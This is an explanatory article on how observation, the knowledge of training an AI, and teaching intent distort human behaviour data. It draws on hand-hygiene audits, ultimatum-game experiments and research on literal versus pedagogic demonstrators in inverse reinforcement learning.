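They did find two weak signs of an effect. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way, but this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Output also responded slightly more to artificial light, which workers knew the researchers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light (one standard deviation) altered output by less than 1%. Izawa, French and Hedge (2011), in *Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments*, analysed copies of the records from another archive and judged all three lighting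 experiments seriously flawed.

Jones examined 270 weeks of records from the relay room. Researchers began a new experimental period in 24 of those weeks, and some working condition changed in 88. Output did not rise systematically after either kind of change. However, Jones could detect only responses to changes, not a constant increase in output from working in the test room, because the researchers had no comparison group.

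One comparison comes close to measuring the effect of observation itself. *The Hawthorne defect* reports that the researchers secretly monitored the women for two weeks before moving them. Geoffroy's figures put output at about 2,400 relays a week both before the move and in the first weeks after it. Output started to climb only after the change in pay. This evidence is weak, because it concerns five women and the disruption of moving could have hidden a gain, but it doesn't support the popular story that being watched raised output.

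A dataset of demonstrations often contains no unobserved behaviour to compare with, for example when everyone in it knew the camera was there in every clip.

### Separating the causes

The label "Hawthorne effect" covers several different causes. People may change what they do because they know someone is watching, or because they enjoy special attention and try harder in return. They may guess what the researcher hopes to see, from cues psychologists call *demand characteristics*, and provide it. Measurement can also change behaviour by giving people feedback, as when the relay assemblers could tell from the clicking machine how fast they were working.

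How well the behaviour reflects a person's values depends on which of these causes changed it. Someone who tries harder for a friendly researcher is still doing the task in their own way, but someone who guesses what the researcher wants may follow a standard they don't hold. An auditor can also remind a nurse who intends to clean their hands but would otherwise forget. In that case, the nurse's watched behaviour may be closer to their values than their unwatched behaviour.

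Researchers in education have tried hardest to isolate these causes. When they test a new teaching method, some add a "Hawthorne" group that gets the extra attention or novelty without the method. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) covers 86 studies with such groups. Of these, 29 mainly matched the attention pupils received, 34 matched the activity, and 23 matched pupils' awareness of being in an experiment.

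Only some of the studies had an untreated group and reported enough statistics, which left 38 usable comparisons. On average, the Hawthorne groups did better than the untreated groups by 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.08), while the teaching methods themselves had an average effect of 0.20. This is good evidence against a large general effect in classrooms, but weaker evidence about awareness in particular, because only eight comparisons tested that and their interval reaches 0.19. Adair and colleagues suspected that the real problem might be pupils' guesses about the purpose of the experiment, which the control groups did not address.

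There is little evidence from outside the laboratory on how participants' guesses about what a study expects affect their behaviour. In *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) found seven relevant studies, only one of which was an experiment.

### Average effects in health research

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Eight were randomised trials, five assigned people to groups by weaker methods than randomisation, and six were observational. Twelve of the 19 found a statistically significant effect of some kind.

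Being observed or studied multiplied the odds of a behaviour by 1.21 on average across eight studies with yes-or-no outcomes (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). That would raise the frequency of a behaviour from 50% to 55%, a shift of 0.19 in log-odds. Answering questions about one's own behaviour had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 1.07 on average. For example, 95% of Swedes interviewed before an election went on to vote, compared with 93% of those interviewed afterwards.

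These averages combine very different results, and McCambridge and colleagues warn that little is certain about the size of the effect or when it occurs. They conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect and recommend that researchers stop using the term without qualification.

### Hand washing with and without an auditor

Hand hygiene is the best-measured example. Hospitals have clear rules about when staff should clean their hands, and many send auditors to watch whether they do. Staff are supposed to do this many times a day, and electronic devices can count how often they do when no auditor is there.

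*The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies, whose estimates of the effect ranged from −6.9% to 65.3%. The effect was 4.2% in one intensive care study and 16.4% in transplant units. It was largest in data from a whole hospital and from a group of general hospitals, and it also differed between wards in the same hospital. Purssell and colleagues found the studies uneven in quality but judged the evidence for an effect on general wards to be clear.

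Strong evidence comes from a hospital where a location system logged every use of hand rub and soap in two units for eight months. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), by Srigley and colleagues, compared hallways where an auditor was visible with hallways where none was. Staff cleaned their hands about three times as often where an auditor was visible. The increase came after the auditor arrived, so auditors had not simply gone where staff were already busy.

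*Quantifying the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance* (2015) describes a similar comparison in a 24-bed intensive care unit in Jena, Germany. Electronic dispensers recorded 21 uses an hour when auditors were watching and 8 when they were not, according to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*. Both studies counted uses rather than how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have, so a busier hour would raise the count even if nobody became more careful.

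*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* measured how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, Brazil, where infrared sensors detected each occasion. When human observers and the electronic system worked side by side, the observers recorded hand cleaning on 65% of occasions and the system on 71%, so the two methods roughly agreed. When an improved version of the system ran day and night without human observers, it recorded 40%. The gap is too large to dismiss, though part of it could come from the upgrade or from the inclusion of night shifts.

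Under noisily rational choice with β = 1, this gap reverses the inferred preference. A system that learned from the watched occasions would infer that staff value cleaning their hands over not cleaning them by 0.88, while one that learned from the unwatched occasions would infer −0.39. The human observers seem to have added 1.27 to the log-odds of hand cleaning, compared with the 0.44 that the kitchen example assumed a camera added to the log-odds of wiping a counter.

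Audits also cover very little of what staff do. In an Australian comparison, *Hand hygiene compliance rates*, human auditors recorded an average of 255 occasions for hand hygiene per quarter, while an automated system recorded 147,308. The compliance rates the auditors reported were highly inflated.

Observers may affect the behaviour they count even when they hide their purpose. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* describes a trial in which observers stood in hospital hallways with a cover story. The researchers limited each visit to 15 minutes because earlier work had found that hand cleaning tends to increase once observers have been on a ward for about that long.

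### Which behaviours change most

A 2024 expert report, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, lists three conditions that influence the effect of being observed: frequent opportunities for observation, low initial compliance, and ease of complying. Comparing hand hygiene with other medical behaviour supports at least the last. The São Paulo figures below come from the study with infrared sensors, and the rest from studies in the 2014 review by McCambridge and colleagues.

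| Behaviour | Without known observation | With known observation | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning hands (intensive care, São Paulo) | 40% | 71% | +1.27 |
| Using hand rub (several intensive care units) | 29% | 45% | +0.69 |
| Cleaning hands (another intensive care unit) | 47% | 55% | +0.32 |
| Prescribing antibiotics for viral illness | 46% | 17% | −1.43 |
| Estimating a baby's weight to within 10% | 67.9% | 68.5% | +0.03 |

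Hospital staff know they should clean their hands, and doing so takes only seconds. Doctors know that antibiotics don't cure viral infections, and they can decide not to prescribe them for those. The obstetricians who estimated babies' weights presumably wanted to be accurate, but being watched can't give someone a skill they lack. In another study from the review, academics who knew that researchers were studying their peer reviews wrote no better reviews than colleagues who didn't know.

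Observation therefore seems to change what people choose to do much more than how well they can do it. The effect is probably largest when people know which choice others would approve of and can easily make it. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that the gap between openly and secretly observed hand cleaning was 7–16 percentage points before 2009 and 30–34 points in studies after the Five Moments for Hand Hygiene became the standard rule that year. A clearer rule may make it easier to perform for an auditor, although the hospitals and methods also differed.

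Some of the variation between settings may come from measuring the effect in percentage points. Doubling the odds of a behaviour raises its rate from 50% to 67% but from 95% to only 97%, so the same effect looks much smaller where most people already comply. That can't explain the obstetricians' results or the negative estimates. These studies don't provide a single correction that could be subtracted from every dataset.

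### Whether people get used to an observer

Purssell and colleagues found that the effect of being observed on hand hygiene appeared temporary in the two studies that estimated its duration. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, compared electronic monitoring with human auditors and also found that the effect was limited in duration and varied over time and with the auditor's location.

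The clearest example of people getting used to an observer comes from another study that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed. When researchers began to sit in on consultations at outpatient clinics, the quality of care that patients reported rose by 13%, then returned to its earlier level after 10 to 15 consultations. The clinicians may have relaxed, or they may have found the extra effort too tiring to keep up.

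Two studies in the review still found differences after more than six months among people who had repeatedly completed questionnaires. But both relied on people's own reports of smoking or drinking, so the questionnaires may have changed what people reported rather than how much they smoked or drank.

If people get used to a camera as clinicians got used to a researcher in the room, the share of clips affected depends on how many each person records. Suppose the effect lasts for a person's first 12 clips. It would then affect every clip from someone who contributed 10, but only 6% of the clips from someone who contributed 200. A developer who wants variety may prefer to record many people briefly, which would make performance effects worse. This calculation is an extrapolation, because people may respond differently to a camera than to a researcher.

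### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can reasonably argue that being observed hardly matters outside a few special situations, and that much of the apparent effect comes from poor comparisons. The factory that gave the effect its name provides little evidence of it, and the average effect in the classroom studies is almost exactly zero. Effects also tend to be smaller in better studies. Across 15 primary-care studies published between 2012 and 2022, the pooled odds ratio was 1.41. It was 1.04 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.09) in the eight studies that provided stronger evidence, compared with 1.79 in the seven weaker ones.

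Hand hygiene also seems especially likely to show a large effect from observation, because staff know the rule, often break it, can follow it in seconds, and know exactly what the auditor is checking. Few household chores meet all these conditions. Towel folding, for example, has no official rule.

The argument from study quality is weaker than it looks, because the randomised trials often tested something milder than observation. In the eight trials that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, nobody watched people perform the behaviour being studied, and most participants only answered questions. A small effect in such trials is weak evidence of how people behave when an auditor stands in the hallway. Poor study quality also doesn't easily explain why machine-recorded hand cleaning increased within sight of an auditor after the auditor arrived.

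Sceptics are right that developers shouldn't assume everyone on camera is performing. The evidence supports a large effect of observation on easy choices with a known right answer, and little or no effect on skill.

### From an auditor to a camera

The hand-hygiene studies compared human auditors, disguised observers and electronic devices, not cameras, so applying their results to filmed demonstrations is an extrapolation. They do suggest that a machine affects people less than a human observer does. The location system in Srigley and colleagues' study ran for eight months, and staff still cleaned their hands far more often when an auditor came into view. However, the system monitored staff whether or not an auditor was in view, so it may have affected their behaviour throughout. Staff may also worry less about a device that counts uses of soap than about video that someone can watch.

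The antibiotics study resembles filming more closely. Researchers audio-recorded ten paediatricians' consultations and collected questionnaires. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study of communication and did not know that the researchers were interested in prescribing. They still prescribed far fewer unnecessary antibiotics during these consultations than in others, which suggests that recording can change behaviour that people don't know is under study. But some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured prescribing, since they relied partly on medical records. The effect of the recorder also can't be separated from that of the questionnaires.

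A worn camera could affect behaviour less than an auditor does, because its wearer usually can't see the lens and the auditors' influence was strongest where staff could see them. It could also affect behaviour more, because it follows its wearer into every room and leaves nowhere to relax. The effect probably also depends on who will watch the video. People who film their own chores for pay may care a good deal about whether a reviewer will accept the clip.

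Studies that leave cameras in cars or workplaces for months could measure more directly how much of the effect of being observed fades, by comparing people's behaviour in the first days with their behaviour later. This comparison would miss any part of the effect that never fades. To measure the whole effect, researchers would need a record from before the camera was installed, such as a car's own log of speed and braking, and would have to make sure people did not know about it at the time.

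If the hospital findings carry over, they imply that filming will distort some inferred values much more than others. People would probably wipe more counters, wash their hands more often and obey more traffic signs on camera, but their grip on a cup or route around a table should change less. A system would then overestimate how much people ordinarily care about hygiene and rules, relative to time and effort.

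Whether this is a problem depends on what the AI system is for. A hospital robot should clean its grippers as often as the rules require, so watched staff are better models for it than unwatched ones. A system that predicts how infections spread needs to know how often staff clean their hands when nobody is watching, and in São Paulo it would badly underestimate the danger if it learned from the audits.

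## People who know their choices will train an AI

A nurse who cleans their hands for an auditor may just want to avoid a bad mark. Someone whose choices will train an AI has a further reason to behave differently, because those choices can affect what the AI does later. Some people already use this influence. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, swipes quickly past some social media videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. This habit led her to test whether other people change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it.

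### Rejecting unfair offers

Treiman and her colleagues used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum.

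Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited people online for two experiments. In the first, 213 people each played 24 rounds as the responder, half with a partner labelled as AI and half with a partner labelled as human. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 players that their choices would train an AI that the players would face in a later session with higher bonuses. These players also saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

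The players who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than those who were not, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. Whether the partner was labelled as AI or human made no detectable difference.

This result could reflect self-interest, since a player who taught the AI to make fair offers might earn more from it later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other participants would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the people who expected to face the AI themselves. Judging from the test statistics, both training groups differed from the control group by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 in the first experiment. Both training groups also rejected more of the fair offers, apparently because they turned down offers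 of $4 more often.

The people who trained an AI for others knew there would be a later session, and may have hoped that other players were training an AI to treat *them* fairly in return. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a further version in which the researchers said that nobody in the study would face the trained AI. The results were very similar, so hope of reciprocity is an unlikely explanation.

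### Being watched, and the second session

The webcam icon may have led people to behave well for an observer, as hospital staff do. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool report five experiments on the game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. According to GovTech, the researchers removed the icon in one experiment, and people training an AI still gave up money to make it fairer.

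Removing the icon took away a reminder, but those players still knew that an AI would learn from their choices. A better argument against mere observation is that the researchers also recorded every choice in the control groups, so being recorded can't by itself explain the difference. The word "train" might still make people feel more closely watched. To test that, the researchers could tell a third group that a person would study each of their choices, with no AI involved.

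When participants played again two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, although the first session took only about five minutes.

The persistence is hard to explain if people were deliberately teaching the AI, because they had no reason to continue once the training was over. Perhaps the first session reminded them of a standard they already held, and they stuck to it. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a university press statement, notes that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, suggests in the statement that the experiment may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair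 offers, and that people "could just be taking the easy way out".

### What a system would infer from the rejections

Suppose a player rejects a low offer partly to teach the AI. Under noisily rational choice with β = 1,

ln [P(accept) / P(reject)] = V − L

where V is the value the player places on accepting the offer and L is the value of the lesson that a rejection would teach. A system that doesn't know about the lesson reads the whole right-hand side as V. It therefore infers that the player dislikes low offers more than they do.

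The 2023 paper shows rejection rates only in charts, but its regression coefficients allow a rough estimate of L. In the second experiment, each step up in the offer raised the log-odds of acceptance by 2.03 in the control group. Training an AI for others lowered the log-odds by 1.55 and increased the effect of each step by 0.46. The paper doesn't specify how the offers were scaled, so the calculation below assumes they were measured in dollars from their average of $3.50. Measuring from zero would imply that people training an AI accepted $4 offers more often than the control group, when they accepted them less often.

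The coefficients also leave the overall level of rejection open, so suppose that a typical person in the control group rejects a $3 offer half the time. The model then gives these rates:

| Offer out of $10 | Rejected by the control group | Rejected when training an AI for others | Inferred value of the lesson (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 88% | 99% | 2.24 |
| $3 | 50% | 86% | 1.78 |
| $4 | 12% | 33% | 1.32 |
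| $5 | 2% | 4% | 0.86 |

The offer that a typical person would reject half the time rises from $3.00 to $3.71. If the researchers instead measured offers in standard deviations, it would rise to about $4.16.

A common way to model a taste for fairness is to subtract a penalty for earning less than the other player. For an offer of x dollars below $5, the value of accepting is

x − α(10 − 2x)

where 10 − 2x is the amount by which the proposer would come out ahead, and α measures how much the responder minds. At the offer a person rejects half the time, this value is zero. An offer of $3.00 gives α = 0.75, and $3.71 gives α = 1.45. So a system that learned from the people training an AI would infer almost twice the dislike of inequality that guides comparable people when no AI is learning.

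This error would change what an AI proposer offers. Suppose the AI tries to earn as much as it can and uses the rates in the table to predict which offers people will accept. If it learned from the control group, it would offer $4 and earn an average of $5.30 a round. If it learned from people who knew they were training it, it would offer an even split of $5 and earn an average of only $4.92 a round against ordinary players.

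### A distortion, or a view about what AI should do

Treiman and colleagues treat the shift as a distortion, and it is one if the aim is to learn how people ordinarily behave. But the choices people made as trainers may be better evidence of how they think an AI should divide money than their ordinary choices are.

People might reject more offers while training an AI because they hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested for such a standard in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. In October 2025, they asked 1,505 people in the United States how socially appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. They paid a bonus to participants who picked the most common answer, a standard way to measure what people believe others approve of. One group judged a human responder, and another judged a large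 language model deciding on a person's behalf.

The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests, although people rated rejections of the three lowest offers about 0.1 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the language model made them. People seem willing to let a machine punish unfair offers, and there is no sign that they want it to do so more often than a person would.

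However, the AI in the 2023 and 2024 experiments was learning to make offers, so what people expect of machines that divide money matters more. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this in September 2025 with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom, using the *dictator game*, in which one player splits the money and the other can't refuse. People rated an even split the most appropriate choice whether a human or a language model decided. When the decision came from a language model, they rated a gift of £3 out of £10 about 0.18 lower and an even split 0.20 lower. Because the even split was also rated lower, much of the difference is probably a dislike of leaving the decision to a machine at all, rather than a stricter standard for machines.

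If people hold humans and machines to much the same norm, they most likely reject more offers when training an AI because they apply that norm more strictly than usual. This is still a guess about motives, because the norm study asked about language models acting for someone else, and none of its participants was training anything.

Follow-up work makes deliberate teaching look less likely. In the three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI was learning to respond to offers that people would make in a later session. A player trying to earn the most money would accept unfair offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept stingy offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign of intuition rather than strategy. The rejections do count against a strategy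 for making money, but someone who wanted AI systems to reject unfair offers would also have rejected them on purpose.

### One contributor among many

People may care less about shaping an AI if their own choices make up only a small part of its training data. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*. Participants made 30 choices between two ways of splitting real money with a partner. An algorithm learned from those choices and made a 31st, which determined half of the participants' total pay.

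When a person's choices were the only training data, it made no significant difference to their choices whether the algorithm's decision affected their own pair or a pair of strangers. This agrees with Treiman's finding that people trained an AI for others much as they did for themselves. But people chose more selfishly when the algorithm also learned from 99 other people, or even from just one. Klockmann and colleagues attribute this to people feeling less responsible.

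Large AI systems learn from far more than 100 people, so the ultimatum-game results may overstate how generously people behave when they contribute to a big dataset. The shift could be strongest with systems that learn from one person or household, such as a home robot that adapts to its owner.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a companion experiment in which some participants learned that their choices would also train the algorithm for a future group. They were no more generous than participants whose choices affected only their own pair. People became fairer when their later pay depended on the future pair's earnings and they had a 50% chance of receiving the other player's share. These results do not contradict Treiman's findings, because everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group,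 was training an algorithm. The experiment shows that people changed their behavior little when their choices also affected future strangers, but it does not show whether knowing about the training had already changed everyone's choices.

### Small stakes and good intentions

Rejecting unfair offers cost players very little money in the 2023 experiments. The researchers picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the player had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. A player who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. People tend to accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and Treiman and colleagues suggest that larger sums might also weaken the effect of training.

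We can also learn little from the studies about face-to-face dealings. Players saw only an anonymous outline of their partner, which may be why it didn't matter whether the partner was labelled as AI. By contrast, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made choices that lowered payoffs more often with AI partners than with human ones, in five games including the ultimatum game. If that is common, a dataset of people dealing with machines could mislead a system about how people treat each other, even if nobody is trying to teach it anything.

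The ultimatum game also has an obvious standard of fairness, so people who wanted to improve the AI pushed it in the same direction. People share no such standard for who should get a donated kidney. Some would favour patients who have waited longest, and others the young or the most urgent cases. If each group exaggerated its own priority to influence the AI, the data would overstate how strongly people disagree, and the result could depend on who exaggerated most. Treiman also warns that other people may have "different agendas", as Tay's users did.

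People with good intentions can also cause problems when they train an AI. Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully because they know they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where yellow lights are short and drivers often run them, a car that learned from these careful drivers might brake when the driver behind expects it to keep going.

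## Showing a task compared with doing it

Some people, unlike Treiman's careful drivers, change their behaviour for a learner in ways that make their values easier to infer. Ho and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. Someone cooking alone washes their hands quickly after touching the raw meat. Someone cooking in front of a beginner may make a point of washing them thoroughly, so that the beginner learns to keep raw chicken away from other food. A recording of this would overstate how long the cook usually spends washing their hands, but it would give clearer evidence of what the cook cares about than a recording of a quick wash.

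A *literal* demonstrator simply does the task, while a *pedagogic* demonstrator acts so as to teach an onlooker what matters.

### How a teacher picks a path

The three steps of Ho and colleagues' model are easiest to follow with an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019). A robot knows that people may walk on the pavement, but not whether they may also walk on the grass. It starts with even odds and has to learn the answer from watching a single walk.

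The first step is to model a literal demonstrator, whose choices are noisily rational. If the grass is open, both routes are equally good, so the demonstrator takes each half the time. If the grass is off limits, they take the pavement.

The second step is an observer who works backwards from the walk with Bayes' rule. A walk across the grass shows that the grass is open. A walk along the pavement is weaker evidence, because people take the pavement half the time even when the grass is open. It lowers the observer's probability that the grass is open from 1/2 to

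(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The third step is the teacher, who anticipates what the observer will conclude and favours paths that lead to the right conclusion. If the true reward function is R, the teacher shows path j with probability

P_show(j | R) = P_obs(R | j)^α / Σ P_obs(R | j′)^α

where P_obs(R | j) is the probability the observer gives to R after seeing path j, the sum runs over all available paths, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative ones. When the grass is open, the grass path leaves the observer certain of this and the pavement leaves a probability of 1/3. With α = 1, the teacher therefore takes the grass 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a literal demonstrator. With α = 2 the figure is 90%, and as α grows it approaches 100%.

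Good teachers choose examples the same way. A student learns what "even" means much better from 2, 18 and 202 than from 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either sequence.

### Detours and loops

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. In the first, 60 people recruited online moved around a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Some routes could have led to either of two goals for most of the way, while others made one goal clear early on. For two of the goals, people in the showing group took the revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. The showing group did this even though reaching the goal would have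 revealed its location anyway.

For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the people showing the task swerved more often on the way there, perhaps to make their final approach look deliberate. The model captures much, but not all, of how people teach.

The second experiment was about rewards that carry over to new settings. Another 60 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles to reach a yellow goal. Each colour was either safe or deducted two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. The researchers told one group that an observer would watch their moves and then use what the observer had learned on a different grid, and that the observer's points would be added to their own bonus.

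People just doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points, since there was no penalty for extra steps on safe tiles.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people showing the task than from those of people just doing it. Performing for a learner can therefore improve a system's inferences, even if the system is given no information about the performance.

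People also learn more from watching someone show a task than from watching someone do it. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) played 464 recordings from the second experiment to new viewers, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high for recordings of showing as for those of doing. Telling viewers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from what the demonstrators did.

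Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, found a similar pattern in a task where players did lose points for taking steps. Some tiles could throw the player forward two squares, and demonstrators had to show whether these tiles worked usually or only occasionally. People showing the task made more jumps than people just doing it, including more that risked landing on a penalty tile. A risky jump is informative because nobody would try it with a tile they expected to fail. Viewers had more than twice the odds of answering correctly when they watched recordings of showing instead of doing, but telling them about the teaching had no detectable effect.

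Knowing that someone is teaching can matter more when the action would otherwise look pointless. The 2020 paper discusses an earlier study in which an experimenter put a magnetic block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds later tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks if the experimenter had first said "Look, watch this" than if the experimenter had not spoken to them.

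### Mistaking a lesson for a liking

The algorithm succeeded with the coloured tiles partly because Ho and colleagues did not let it assign a value above zero to any tile except the goal. Without that limit, it could have inferred from someone's loops over orange tiles that the person enjoyed orange.

In the grass example, if the grass is open and both routes are equally good, a teacher with α = 1 still takes the grass 75% of the time. A system that estimates how much people like each surface, and assumes they are not teaching, would infer a preference for grass of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, when the true preference is zero. This error is as large as the one caused by the reviewer who liked tidy kitchens.

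So the same walk can help a system infer whether people may use the grass but mislead it about how much they like it. Imitation learning has a different problem, because it copies the emphasis along with the action. A kitchen robot trained on the cook's lesson would scrub with exaggerated care every time, even with no beginner watching.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

If people teach, it seems sensible to build systems that expect to be taught. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supports this formally with a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The paper proves that it is not optimal for the person to act as if alone. The person has an incentive to act informatively because this makes the robot more helpful (*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*,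 2017). In a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but picking up an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot about the recipe.

A robot that expects people to teach can learn more from each action, but it may draw the wrong conclusion if the person is not teaching. Milli and Dragan compare the four possible pairings of person and robot. Their *literal robot* assumes that people just do the task, and their *pedagogic robot* assumes that people teach the literal robot.

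Suppose a teacher always crosses the grass when it is open. After seeing someone take the pavement, the pedagogic robot infers with certainty that the grass is off limits, while the literal robot still assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being open. The pedagogic robot's inference is correct if the person is teaching, but it may be false if the person just happened to take the pavement.

The table shows the average squared error of the probability each robot assigns to the grass being open. The truth counts as 1 if the grass is open and 0 if it is not, and the two cases are equally common. The last row adds a robot that assigns a 50% probability to the person teaching.

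| Robot's assumption | Person is teaching | Person is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 0 | 0.250 |
| Person is just walking | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.020 | 0.180 |

Each of the first two robots does worse when its assumption is false than the robot that makes the correct assumption. But the error is 0.250 when a robot mistakes a walker for a teacher, and only 0.056 when it mistakes a teacher for a walker.

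Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the teacher, let R₀ and R₁ be the literal and pedagogic robots, and let U be the payoff of a pair. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. Therefore, a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

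This is less decisive than it sounds, because the two mismatched pairs have different people in them as well as different robots, and part of the gap arises because teachers are easier to learn from. A developer usually chooses only the robot, and so needs to compare robots that face the same person. In the grass example, wrongly assuming that a teacher is just walking adds 0.056 to the error, and wrongly assuming that a walker is teaching adds 0.083. The literal robot is therefore better on average unless more than 60% of people are teaching. That percentage depends on the task, but the theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worse case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's.

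If the developer knows roughly how many people teach, a robot that allows for both teachers and walkers can have a lower average error than either the literal or the pedagogic robot. With equal numbers of teachers and walkers, the average error is 0.100 for this robot (last row), 0.111 for the literal robot and 0.125 for the pedagogic one.

### Real teachers and the model of them

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment. They used the 2018 paper's model of a teacher, who weighs the points they win against how much each step moves the observer's belief towards the truth. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

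However, the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who *were* teaching. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did in simulations, where the teachers behaved exactly according to the model. It must therefore have done worse than expected because real teachers differ from the model.

Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

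This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%. The same is true in the grass example, where 70% is above the 60% needed for assuming teaching to help. Real teachers must also differ from the model in some way that the researchers did not identify.

A model in which people choose each move by the literal rule half the time and by the teaching rule the other half predicted the teachers' moves far better than either rule alone. But giving the pedagogic robot this model did not improve its estimates of the rewards.

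This can happen because inference depends only on how behaviour differs between reward functions. Suppose teachers loop a lot regardless of which colours are safe. A model that includes the looping will predict their moves better, but the looping doesn't help the robot work out which colours are safe.

Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a model that predicts actions better can even be worse at inferring goals. To put the example in terms of drinks, suppose three people want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers reach for the teapot and one for a cup, while four of the coffee drinkers reach for the coffee pot and two for a cup. One model correctly predicts that a third of each group reaches for a cup. Another is right about the tea drinkers but predicts that two-thirds of the coffee drinkers reach for a cup. The first model assigns the nine actions four times the probability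 that the second does.

Reaching for a pot reveals the goal under both models, so only reaching for a cup is ambiguous. With even prior odds, the first model leaves the chance that someone reaching for a cup wants coffee at 1/2, while the second raises it to 2/3. Two of the three people who reached for a cup did want coffee, so the second model gives the true goals of all nine people a joint probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the first.

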